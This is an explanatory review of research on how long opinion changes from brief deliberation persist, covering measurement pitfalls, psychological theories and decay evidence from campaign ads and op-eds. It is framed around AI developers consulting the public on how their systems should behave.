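# How Long Opinion Changes from Brief Deliberation Last

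## The question and how lasting change is measured

People who spend an hour or a weekend discussing a public question often change their opinions. Researchers usually measure the change by asking participants the same questions before and after the discussion. Less often, they ask again weeks or months later. A large change can disappear within a month, so researchers need to measure how long a change lasts separately from its size.

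The difference matters in practice. A company that develops an AI system might invite a few hundred members of the public to discuss for an hour how the system should behave, including whether it should give medical advice to a teenager. They read a short briefing, argue in small groups and vote on some rules. The company adds the winning rules to its value specification, a written statement of the values or rules that developers train an AI system to follow, and the system then follows those rules for years. If most of the participants would have voted differently by the following spring, the rules reflect only what they thought on the day of the discussion, which may not be what the company wanted. Developers and researchers have already held roughly similar sessions.

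Deliberation here means discussion in which people weigh balanced information and opposing reasons before giving an opinion. Persuasion is an attempt to move someone towards a position chosen in advance. A canvasser who wants a yes vote is persuading, while a moderator who hands out the case for each side and has no stake in the result is running a deliberation. Both can produce the same change in questionnaire answers, which is one reason studies of persuasion are useful here.

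Deliberative polls and citizens' panels are two formats for organised deliberation. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they are briefed, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, usually over a weekend. A citizens' panel is a smaller group of selected citizens who study and discuss an issue over one or more days. Organisers of both hope participants will form considered judgements, meaning opinions held after weighing the relevant information and reasons. How carefully someone weighed an opinion doesn't determine how long it lasts, since people can forget carefully weighed reasons within months and many keep a prejudice for life without weighing anything.

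Few researchers have followed up with participants after hour-long group deliberation. Most of the evidence comes from single messages and conversations of a few minutes, or from deliberations that last a whole weekend, so any conclusion about hour-long deliberation is partly an interpolation.

It also matters what kind of opinion changed. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, distinguish beliefs about what is true or false from attitudes, which are positive or negative feelings towards something. Opinions about how an AI system should behave mix the two. For example, the view that the system should refuse to discuss drug doses with anyone under eighteen is a policy opinion. It depends on a factual belief about how often such answers do harm, a moral judgement about whether it is wrong to keep the truth from a frightened teenager, and basic values, such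 as how much freedom a person would give up for safety. An hour's discussion might correct the factual belief and reverse the policy opinion without changing the person's values. Evidence that a change in one of these lasts is therefore weak evidence about changes in the others.

### Three surveys and a control group

In the standard design, researchers ask participants the same questions before the session, as soon as it ends, and in a follow-up survey weeks or months later. A control group, ideally chosen at random from the same pool, answers the same surveys at the same times but does not take part in the session.

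The immediate effect is the change measured at the end of the session, compared with the control group where there is one. The retained share is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. With every change counted from the first survey, the formula is:

retained share = (treated change − control change, at follow-up) ÷ (treated change − control change, straight after)

Experimenters call the people who took part "treated". A retained share of 1, or 100%, means the whole effect remains, and 0 means none of it does. A figure above 1 means the effect grew, and a negative figure means it reversed. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) uses essentially the same ratio for 18 experiments with a second survey about ten days after the first.

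An invented example shows what the control group is for. Participants rate their agreement with the statement "An AI system should refuse to give medical advice to minors" from 0 to 100, and the averages come out like this:

| | Before | Straight after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 62 | 58 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 58 |

The effect of the session is the change among participants minus the change in the control group. Straight after the session, it is 12 − 2 = 10 points. Six months later it is 8 − 8 = 0, so the retained share is also zero. The participants' row alone would suggest a retained share of two thirds, because agreement rose by 12 points and 8 of those remained. Perhaps the newspapers ran a story in the meantime about a child who followed bad advice, and it changed opinions in both groups.

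Drift can also make a lasting effect look as if it has faded. If the participants had fallen to 52 and the control group to 42, the effect at follow-up would be 2 − (−8) = 10 points, as large as the original, even though the participants' scores alone would suggest that almost none of it remained.

Studies sometimes report a half-life instead, which is the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear. If an effect has a half-life of ten days and keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, a quarter of it remains after twenty days. Researchers can't tell from a single follow-up whether the rate is constant. They need to follow up with participants more than once to see how the effect declines.

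The ratio is unreliable when the immediate effect is small. If a session moved people by 1 point and the follow-up estimate could easily be off by 3, the retained share might come out at 400% or minus 200%, and neither figure would mean anything. Coppock therefore chose most of the experiments with clear immediate effects in mind. The common alternative is worse: researchers run a significance test at follow-up and declare that the effect "persisted" or "did not persist". Coppock cites an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which one framing of a bill raised support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later, when only about half the sample came back. The later figure was statistically indistinguishable from both zero and 0.71, so there was no more basis for concluding that the effect "did not persist" than that it "persisted".

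### What can mislead

Attrition, the loss of participants between the session and the follow-up, is often heavy. In *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, Hill and Kriesi (2001) had 1,062 people in the first two rounds of a Swiss survey but complete answers from only 669 across all four. How much attrition biases the results depends on who leaves. Suppose half the participants in a session moved by 20 points and half did not move, for an average of 10, while the control group stayed still. Six months later, only the movers reply, and they have kept 10 of their 20 points. The retained share is 100% if those 10 points are compared with the original average for all participants, but 50% if they are compared with the original change among the people who answered every time.

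Coppock deals with this by computing both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio only for people who answered the later survey. The method assumes that these people are what Coppock calls "Always-reporters", who would have answered whichever group they were assigned to. That assumption seems reasonable for a ten-minute online questionnaire. It is less reasonable for a session that takes up an evening, because people who enjoyed the discussion may be more willing to reply than people in the control group. Even if the assumption holds, the result describes only the people who answered the later survey.

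Some people repeat an earlier answer because they remember giving it. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) found that 60% of respondents could reproduce their answer after about 20 minutes, and estimated that 17% did so from memory. The others had presumably not changed their minds, or guessed correctly. Memory weakens with time. Rettig and Struminskaya asked 3,809 members of a German online panel what they had answered on an 11-point scale four months earlier. People claimed to remember in 31% of cases, and were right in 34% of those. When they said they did not remember, they were still right 27% of the time. The difference of seven percentage points roughly measures what memory contributed.

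Participants who remember their earlier answers can inflate the retained share in two ways. If they remember their answer from before the session and stick to it for consistency, the immediate effect looks too small. If they remember their answer from the end of the session and repeat it at follow-up, the later effect looks too large. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, but only by small amounts. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, concluded that asking a question both before and after does not change the measured effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found that it shrinks effects slightly, based on a larger set of experiments with 13,163 American adults. They still recommended the design in most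 cases because it makes estimates much more precise.

Participants may also answer to please the researchers, which is called a demand effect. The wish to please is strongest just after the session and has probably gone by the follow-up survey. This lowers the retained share and makes it look as if an opinion changed and then faded, when it never changed at all. The risk appears slight in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told some of their more than 12,000 respondents what the experimenters hoped to find, and the results did not change. Even paying people to give the hoped-for answer made no detectable difference on average. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, induced demand effects in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers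 spread). A recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also judges the likely impact limited.

Mummolo and Peterson point out, however, that demand effects in laboratory work come mainly from the subtle cues researchers give when they deal with participants in person. A moderated discussion involves a good deal of this contact, unlike an online questionnaire. Even a modest amount of politeness could distort the retained share. If an immediate effect of 0.30 standard deviations included 0.13 of politeness, and 0.15 remained at follow-up, the retained share would appear to be 50% when it was really 88% (0.15 out of 0.17).

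Regression to the mean is harder to spot because it occurs without anyone doing anything. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. In *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, Yu and Chen (2015) had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, told them that other students' average rating was on the screen but invisible, and had them rate the faces again half an hour later. Under the analysis used in earlier studies, the new ratings appeared to have shifted towards the group's opinion, which no participant had seen. The shift disappeared once the analysis accounted for the first ratings. Thirteen people are far too few to establish anything about conformity, but the study was meant to show that the earlier analysis could produce apparent conformity where none was possible.

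Regression to the mean can easily mislead researchers studying deliberation. Participants who held the most extreme views before the session tend to grow more moderate with or without a discussion, and those who moved furthest during it tend to slide back afterwards. Researchers can account for this by comparing each group with members of the control group selected by the same rule.

Averages can also hide individual changes. If half the participants move up 20 points and the other half move down 20, the immediate effect is zero and the retained share cannot be calculated, even though every participant changed their mind. In a subtler example from Coppock, half the sample shifts by one point immediately and later loses the whole shift, while the other half does not react at first but later shifts by one point. The average effect is half a point both times, so the retained share is 100%, yet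 nobody kept the change that the first survey recorded. Refining the formula cannot solve this problem, because researchers never see the same person both with and without the session.

### What "it faded" can mean

The effect may be much smaller at follow-up even when attrition, memory and the other factors are under control. Participants may have returned to their old view, moved to a third view that differs from both the old one and the one they held at the end of the session, or answered more or less at random all along. For a developer who wants to consult these people, a return means that the session's influence wore off, a third view may mean that people kept thinking, and random answers mean that there was never much of an opinion to record.

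A scale from agree to disagree can hide why a participant's opinion moved partway back. Someone who goes from 30 to 70 and then to 50 might have lost half of the change, or might have worked out a compromise that feels more settled than either earlier position. To find out which, researchers would have to ask for reasons or measure the opinion again later.

To recognise random answering, researchers need to know the question's response instability, which is how often people answer it differently on another occasion with no intervention in between. They measure this in the control group. Suppose 30 participants switch from no to yes during a session, and 12 of them are back at no six months later. If 15% of the control group change their answer over the same six months, instability alone would account for four or five of the 12. It would probably account for more, because people who answer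 at random are bound to be over-represented among those who switched.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, express these possibilities as two mathematical models. In the active updating model, a person's answer is their previous answer plus any new influence since then, *yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ*, so a shift carries forward into every later answer. In the settled dispositions model, the answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a passing influence, *yₜ = U + vₜ*, so a shift does not last. Either model can include a lot of random noise or very little, so they treat the consistency of answers separately. They fitted the models to 183 questions that the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, put repeatedly to the same people between 2006 and 2014. The pattern was mixed but closer to settled dispositions, and most of the observed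 change was short-lived or measurement error. This gives some reason to doubt that an hour of discussion has a lasting effect. But the respondents were living their ordinary lives, so the result does not rule out that an organised discussion is one of the rarer events that do shift a baseline.

Hill and Kriesi classified people, rather than questions, by how stable their opinions were. Four times over nearly two years, they asked Swiss respondents about six policies to curb pollution from cars. "Opinion holders" stayed on one side throughout. "Durable changers" switched sides once, or formed an opinion for the first time, and then kept it. "Vacillating changers" gave answers that did not depend on their earlier ones. A vacillating changer can give consistent answers by chance, so the statistical model estimates each respondent's probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning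 them to one.

The fourth survey, a second follow-up, is worth running because it helps distinguish people who have returned to an old view from people who answer at random. Either could say no before a session, yes straight after it and no at the first follow-up. At the second follow-up, someone who has returned to an old view will probably say no again, while someone answering at random may say yes or no. Most studies of deliberation stop before that point. Unstable answers aren't necessarily meaningless, however. In *Beyond Black and White*, Agerberg and Christensen argue that we should expect them from people who are uncertain what they think about an issue, and that they don't show those people to be incompetent citizens.

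## Psychological theories of why changed opinions last or fade

Psychologists and political scientists disagree about what a person stores in memory when an opinion changes, so their theories differ on how long the change should last. Researchers developed most of these theories to explain reactions to advertisements, speeches and news. Applying them to an hour of deliberation takes some guesswork, because people who deliberate also have to respond to each other.

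### Careful thought and surface cues

The elaboration likelihood model grew out of attempts to explain why some persuasive messages had lasting effects and others did not. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) traced the difference to how much people engage in "elaboration", which is careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. Elaboration usually involves relating the arguments to what one already knows and adding one's own thoughts.

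Suppose a participant hears an argument that an AI system should refuse to give medical advice to minors. To think it through, she needs a motive, perhaps because she has children, and the ability, which includes background knowledge and freedom from distraction. If she has both, she examines the argument and reacts with favourable or unfavourable thoughts. If one kind predominates and she stores those thoughts in memory, her attitude changes by what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. Someone who lacks the motive or the ability may still change their mind by the peripheral route, relying on a cue such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

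Petty and Cacioppo predict that changes by the central route last longer and resist counterarguments better, because the person has connected the new attitude to other beliefs. A participant who agreed with the rule because a doctor in the group supported it has little reason to keep agreeing after forgetting the doctor, while one who worked out why a frightened teenager might misread a dosage can reconstruct that reasoning later.

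An hour of deliberation should favour the central route, because the briefing gives participants knowledge and the prospect of defending a view gives them a reason to think. But a group also provides cues such as confident speakers and visible majorities, and people feel surer of an opinion when others share it. Under the model, two participants whose opinions moved equally far could therefore differ a great deal six months later, and the survey at the end of the session would not show which of them had followed the group.

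*Beyond Polarization* (2026) proposes checking whether participants change places when ranked by opinion. Suppose four people start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale of agreement and finish at 40, 45, 55 and 60. Their opinions have moved closer together but kept the same order, which may be mere conformity. If they finish at 55, 30, 75 and 50 instead, the order has changed, which may mean that they responded to the substance of the discussion. But random answers also change the order, so the test needs a control group to show how much it changes without discussion.

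Researchers can't safely measure how hard participants thought by asking them. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) distinguishes the actual extent of people's elaboration from their own impression of it. Hard thinking also doesn't guarantee a fair judgement. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration from biased elaboration, in which an existing attitude steers the thoughts that come up. A person could spend the hour building a better defence of a prejudice, and the model would predict that the resulting opinion lasts. Researchers have since tested the model's prediction about persistence using AI systems as the persuaders.

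### The considerations that come to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) assume that most people have no ready-made opinions as specific as the questions in a typical survey. In their theory, people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind at that moment.

The political scientist Zaller built this into a larger model with three stages: reception, acceptance and sampling. Smets and Isernia explain the first two in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*. People who pay more attention to politics receive more messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, the stable leanings they bring to politics, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Each message they accept becomes a "consideration", a reason for leaning one way or the other. At the sampling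 stage, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

A made-up example shows how an opinion fades under this model. Before the session, a participant can think of two reasons for the rule on medical advice and three against, so 40% of the reasons are in favour. The discussion adds four reasons for and one against, which makes six out of ten, or 60%. A month later, the participant can still think of the original five reasons but only one of the new ones, which is in favour. The balance is now three against three, so half of the 20-point change has gone, even though the participant has not reconsidered any of the reasons.

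If this model is right, an hour of deliberation should clearly change opinions on the day, and the change should shrink as time passes unless news or conversation keeps bringing the arguments back to mind. A reminder should also restore part of the change. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants to recall the discussion before they answer the follow-up survey.

Zaller conceded that his model "makes no allowance for citizens to think, reason, or deliberate about politics". In it, informed people react to cues about which side a message comes from, and uninformed people tend to accept whatever they hear. Smets and Isernia reason that if the model were right, a deliberative poll would leave people ambivalent or even confused, because balanced materials make partisan cues harder to spot. They used EuroPolis, a deliberative poll held around the 2009 European Parliament elections,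 to compare the model with two rivals. In one, people interpret arguments through their predispositions, and in the other, they change their views because of new knowledge and a wider range of arguments.

Predispositions mattered more than either Zaller's model or the deliberative model allows. On the European Union and climate change, participants' beliefs became more nuanced, but on immigration the discussion strengthened their existing leanings. The last survey came only weeks after the election, so the study is better evidence of how people form opinions than of how long they keep them. Still, it suggests that opinion changes may fade at different rates on different topics.

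Zaller later acknowledged that the model leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of "issue publics", people who care strongly about a particular issue. A nurse or the parent of a sick child may already have an opinion before a session on medical advice.

### Keeping the verdict and forgetting the reasons

According to the theory of on-line processing (the name is unrelated to the internet), people form an overall judgement as they receive information, and each argument makes that judgement more or less favourable. They remember the judgement and can report it when asked, even if they have forgotten the arguments. Similarly, many people can confidently recommend a novel years after forgetting its plot.

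In memory-based judgement, the opposite of on-line processing, people form an opinion from what they can recall at the time, as in Zaller's model. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, credit the distinction to the psychologists Hastie and Park. On-line processing has much the same form as Kiley and Vaisey's active updating model, because in both, each new influence carries forward into the next answer.

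On-line processing predicts that an opinion changed by an hour of deliberation will last until new arguments change it again, even if participants can no longer explain it. Ending the session with a vote should help the change last, because everyone has to reach a verdict. Researchers could test this theory against Zaller's model by measuring both opinions and recall at follow-up. If people who have forgotten nearly everything from the session still hold their new opinion, that would be evidence against Zaller's model.

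Some of the data Kumkale and Albarracín collected suggest this. Among people who had read or heard a message from a credible source, memory of its content fell by 0.70 standard deviations between the first test and the later one, while agreement fell by only 0.21. The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation of recall is not equivalent to one of agreement and the figures come from different sets of experiments.

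Agreement fell even though all the participants had reported an opinion right after the message and so had a verdict to retrieve. Kumkale and Albarracín conclude that people partly reconstruct their attitudes. People may have trouble retrieving the earlier verdict, or a recent verdict may have the most influence at first and later be outweighed by the arguments, simply because there were several arguments and only one verdict.

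### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues compared the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it. Hovland's team called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect.

The usual explanation involves a message and a reason to distrust it, which psychologists call a discounting cue. Someone hears a good argument, learns that the speaker has something to gain, and dismisses it. Over the following weeks, they stop associating the argument with the speaker. They still recall the argument but not their reason for dismissing it, so their agreement rises. In a deliberation, this could happen to a participant who finds a point convincing and then learns that the person who made it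 works for an AI company.

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Each experiment had to include a persuasive message, a successful discounting cue and at least two later measurements of opinion. The first delayed measurement came an average of 18 days after the message. Many of the experiments also included people who received no message, or who received it from a credible source, so the meta-analysis also provides an estimate of ordinary decay. The table gives effects in standard deviations, compared with people who received no message. The retained shares are calculated from the other two columns.

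| Message | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a credible source | 0.63 | 0.30 | 48% |
| With no cue about its source | 0.56 | 0.34 | 61% |
| With a discounting cue | 0.19 | 0.30 | 158% |

Roughly half the effect of an ordinary message remained after two and a half weeks. If the loss continued at a constant rate, the half-life would be about 17 days for a message from a credible source and 25 days for a message without a cue. That constant rate is a guess, because most experiments had only one follow-up. A statistical model that lets the true effect vary between experiments gives a lower retained share for credible sources, about 41%.

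The 158% is mostly not a sleeper effect. When Kumkale and Albarracín measured change within each group, agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations among people who received a discounting cue, and by the same amount among people who received no message. On average, discredited messages kept their effect, while credible ones lost some of theirs. The figures in the table come from smaller and partly different sets of experiments, which may explain why they differ from these results.

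Agreement actually increased over time only when the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments. It rose by about 0.25 when the experimenters repeated the message, or chose a topic that mattered to the participants or that they already knew well. Petty and Cacioppo had predicted that people would need to take in the arguments properly before finding a reason to reject them. In an experiment by Mazursky and Schul with a car advertisement, people told to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments became more favourable over time, by 0.59. Those not given these instructions became less favourable, by 0.26, though that decline could easily be due to chance.

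Forgetting the discounting cue seems to contribute to the sleeper effect, as the theory predicts. The effect was larger where fewer people remembered the cue, but only 11 data sets had the relevant figures. That is little evidence after half a century of research on an effect that supposedly depends on forgetting.

The decay estimates are only a loose guide to how long opinion changes from deliberation last. University students made up 88% of the samples, the typical group receiving a discounting cue had 27 people, and 96% of the data sets used one-sided messages. Changes from a group discussion might last longer because people hear objections and answer them, or fade faster because more of the immediate effect is politeness.

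### Returning to a baseline

According to the settled-dispositions view, people have a baseline opinion on most questions by adulthood, and events move them away from it only temporarily. The theories above instead concern what people remember of a message.

Kiley and Vaisey tested this with people who had answered the same questions three times over four years. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people return to a baseline, the first two answers are equally informative. The formula is:

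predicted third answer = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

Here *α* is a constant and *β* measures how consistently people answer. The weight *φ* is 0.5 if people return to a baseline and approaches 1 if their changes last.

For most of the 183 questions, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of them there was no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If these changes were only noise or passing moods, about 129 of the 257 should have repeated their new answer in the third survey. The actual number was 147, so about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change. On most questions the figure was below 1%, and it never exceeded 5%.

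The exceptions include all six questions on gay rights, which showed some lasting change in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Changes in party affiliation and churchgoing also tended to last, perhaps because other people and institutions help maintain them. If so, opinions formed in a session should last longer when the participants keep meeting. On several questions, including general political outlook, lasting change appeared only among people aged 30 or younger.

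Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest *φ*, largely because the president changed between two of the surveys. Questions about "AI systems" could easily have a high *φ* for the same reason, since people will have different systems in mind a year later.

Measurement error pushes *φ* towards 0.5, so Kiley and Vaisey may have missed some lasting change. In the doctoral thesis *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley also allows for two kinds of people with settled dispositions, and examines whether their answers to 544 questions express durable opinions or are temporary constructions from stored considerations. Zaller's model can therefore be true of someone who always returns to the same baseline, provided their stock of considerations stays much the same.

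Other researchers find more movement over longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and cites growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major transitions in life. An hour's discussion is not a major transition, so this evidence gives little reason to expect its effects to last. A more serious gap is that the surveys Kiley and Vaisey used were two years apart, so a change that lasted eighteen months would have looked the same as one that vanished overnight. Their results suggest that the effect of an hour's discussion will eventually disappear, but they don't show how soon.

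### Changes that surface later

In all these theories, apart from the special case of the sleeper effect, the survey at the end of the session fairly measures the session's effect. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued in 2006 that it may understate the effect. People often discuss politics but seldom visibly change their minds. Mackie's explanation is that each attitude belongs to a network of others that support it. An argument strong enough to overturn an isolated opinion may fail to overturn one with that support, but it can still weaken part of the network. On his account, the effects of deliberation are typically latent, indirect, delayed or disguised.

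Suppose a participant opposes the rule on medical advice because he thinks that teenagers can find the same information elsewhere, that parents should decide, and that companies refuse requests mainly to protect themselves. The discussion persuades him that the first belief is wrong, but he still opposes the rule because of the other two, so the survey records no effect. Four months later, his daughter follows some bad advice. This changes his mind about parents, and he stops opposing the rule. Without the discussion, he would still have had two reasons, which might have been enough to keep him opposed.

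This would make the retained share useless, because the immediate effect would be close to zero. The same network of beliefs could also make a visible change fade. If a participant changes the main opinion but none of the beliefs around it, those beliefs may move it back toward where it started.

The argument's weakness is that any null result can be explained away as an effect that has not appeared yet. To test it, researchers would have to name the linked beliefs in advance, measure them at the end of the session, and check whether they predict later changes in the main opinion among participants but not in the control group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* offers some evidence that deliberation works through something other than the opinions under discussion. It attributes differences in voting a year after a deliberative weekend to greater political engagement.

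### Predictions for a day, a month and a year

None of the theories includes a rate of decay, so the table can give only a direction and a rough size. More than one theory may be right, since some participants may store a conclusion while others rebuild their opinion each time.

| Theory | One day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood: careful thought | Nearly all of the change remains | Most remains | Much remains |
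| Elaboration likelihood: surface cues | Much remains | Little remains | Almost none remains |
| Zaller's model | Most remains | Less remains, as arguments stop coming to mind | Little remains, unless something revives the arguments |
| On-line processing | Nearly all remains | Nearly all remains, though people forget the reasons | Most remains, unless new arguments move the verdict |
| Settled dispositions | Some may remain | Uncertain, because the speed of return is unknown | Little or none remains |
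| Sleeper effect | A discredited argument has little influence | Its influence may grow | Its influence lasts only if people remember the argument |
| Mackie's argument | Linked beliefs change, with little visible effect | The main opinion may begin to move | The main opinion may change more than it did on the day |

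## Experiments with single messages and advertisements

Experiments can measure the decay rates that the theories do not specify. The shortest interventions are advertisements and newspaper articles, which take from a few seconds to a few minutes. Some of their effects disappear within a week.

### Campaign advertising

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports what it describes as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. In January 2006, the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers choose at random when its television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how heavily they would run. The experiment used about $2 million of television and radio time. Interviewers telephoned voters every day, so the researchers could compare markets where the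 advertisements were running with markets where they hadn't started.

Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the television advertisements aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. A week later the effect was practically zero (−0.17 points). The main advertisement showed landscapes while Perry spoke of being proud of Texas, so viewers had few arguments to remember.

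*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, including Zaller, 2013) estimated the decay day by day, because weekly averages can't show how quickly an effect fades within the week. The team matched telephone interviews with about 12,000 people from the last two months of the 2000 presidential race to records of the advertising in each person's media market. An advertisement shown on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as one shown during the previous six weeks. The half-life was about four days, and 5–10% of the effect remained after 42 days. In the 2006 elections for governor and Congress, the immediate effect was about five times as large, but its half-life was only one to two days and no effect was detectable after about five days.

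Nobody randomised these advertisements, so the estimates depend on how well the team controlled for news coverage, canvassing and other campaign activity at the same time. As a check, the team separately analysed people who said they watched no television news and found no sign of an effect. But there were only 864 of them, too few to rule out an effect as large as everyone else's.

County election results showed the same steep decline. Advertisements from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on votes per viewing as those from the six weeks before. Opinions that would have faded within days still influenced how people voted. Such short-lived opinions could also influence a vote at the end of a deliberation session.

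Competing messages may prevent even a short-lived effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. In the 40 earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The nine new studies averaged zero. Contact more than two months before the election had an average effect of 2.13 points when researchers measured it immediately, though the margin of error just included zero, and −0.59 points when they measured it later.

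Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters close to a general election can rely on party labels and have already heard both sides' arguments. In ballot measures, which have no party labels, campaign contact had an average effect of 3.23 points. The question of whether an AI system should give medical advice to teenagers is probably closer to a ballot measure, at least until the parties take opposite sides on it.

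### Three ways an effect can fade

Decay at a constant proportional rate is called exponential:

E(t) = E(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Here E(0) is the immediate effect, E(t) is the effect after *t* days and *h* is the half-life. In power-law decay, the loss is steep at first and then slows down:

E(t) = E(0) × (1 + t)^(−d)

A larger *d* means faster decay. In the third possibility, part of the effect fades and the rest is permanent. If *f* is the permanent share, or floor, the formula is:

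E(t) = E(0) × [f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)]

Suppose half of an effect remains at a one-week follow-up. An exponential curve with a half-life of seven days fits this result exactly, as do a power law with *d* = 1/3 and a curve with a floor of one third and a half-life of 3.5 days for the rest. The table shows the share retained at other times under each curve.

| Time since the message | Exponential | Power law | Decay to a floor |
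|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 91% | 79% | 88% |
| 1 week | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 days | 5% | 32% | 34% |
| 1 year | 0% | 14% | 33% |

If the immediate effect was 12 points, the three curves predict effects of 0, 1.7 and 4 points after a year. A second follow-up at 30 days would show whether the exponential curve is wrong, but would hardly help distinguish the other two. The power law has no single half-life, because the effect takes 7 days to halve, another 56 days to halve again and another 448 to halve a third time.

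Estimates of how long advertising effects last depend heavily on the curve fitted to the data. For the 2000 election, Hill and colleagues estimated a half-life of 11 days with an exponential curve and 2 days with a power law, and the two curves fitted almost equally well. They preferred curves with a steep early drop because a simpler comparison of blocks of days showed the same pattern. If the curves are extended to a full year, 2.6% of the effect would remain under the power law and almost none under the exponential.

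The best evidence for a lower bound comes from newspaper opinion articles (op-eds). In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited 3,567 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to read one of five op-eds or none. All five op-eds took libertarian positions, such as support for a flat tax, and took two to four minutes to read. Each op-ed moved opinions on its own topic by 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations and had little effect on opinions about the other topics.

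About 84% of the participants answered again after 10 days and 69% after 30. Coppock reports that 52% of the immediate effect remained at the first follow-up and 50% at the second. The decline had almost stopped, whereas an exponential curve through 52% at day 10 would have fallen to 14% by day 30, and a power law to about 39%. In a second experiment, with 2,169 journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals, the immediate effects were smaller, but again about half remained after 10 days.

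A curve that looks flat at 30 days may still be falling slowly. If the effect remaining at day 10 then decayed with a half-life of 200 days, 49% of the original effect would be left at day 30, which is well within the margin of error, but only 15% would be left after a year.

Research on climate messages gives less reason to expect much of an effect to last. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. A week later, the retained share was 32% after one message and 83% after three, although three messages did not persuade people more overall. After eight weeks, the difference had disappeared and only 6–8% of individuals were still persuaded. This is a share of people, not of the effect, so it isn't directly comparable with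 the 50% for op-eds. Still, the results suggest that repetition delays the decline without preventing it.

### Framing, new information and party cues

Coppock used 18 experiments to test whether the content of a message affects how long its effect lasts. Some messages mainly framed or primed an issue by drawing attention to something people already knew or felt. In one experiment, the question about gun control referred to either public safety or individual rights. Other messages supplied new information, such as research on whether capital punishment deters crime.

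On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained after about ten days. In the experiments where Coppock had predicted strong persistence, all based on new information, 58% remained. The share was 34% where he had predicted moderate persistence and 18% where he had predicted weak persistence. The evidence on capital punishment kept 93% of its effect, while the large effect of the gun-control wording disappeared.

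Coppock's explanation resembles Zaller's model, except that some considerations count for more than others. If a survey question begins "Thinking about children's safety" and then asks whether an AI system should give medical advice to minors, safety gets more weight than usual in the answer. When the same person later sees the question without those words, the weight can return to normal, and they may since have heard someone frame the issue as a teenager's right to know. A person who instead learns how often such systems get a dose wrong gains a new consideration, which can come to mind however the question is worded.

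Many messages both prime people and inform them. Coppock and colleagues suggest that the effect of the op-eds fell by half and then levelled off because the priming wore off within days while the information stayed with readers.

This explanation is less well established than the percentages make it look. The experiments differed in topic as well as in type of message. Coppock also had to judge which type each message belonged to and, after seeing the results, would have made different predictions for the gun-control experiment and for one that used statements by senators. Results also varied between samples within the same experiment. Arguments about free trade retained 12% of their effect in a nationally representative sample and 49% on Mechanical Turk.

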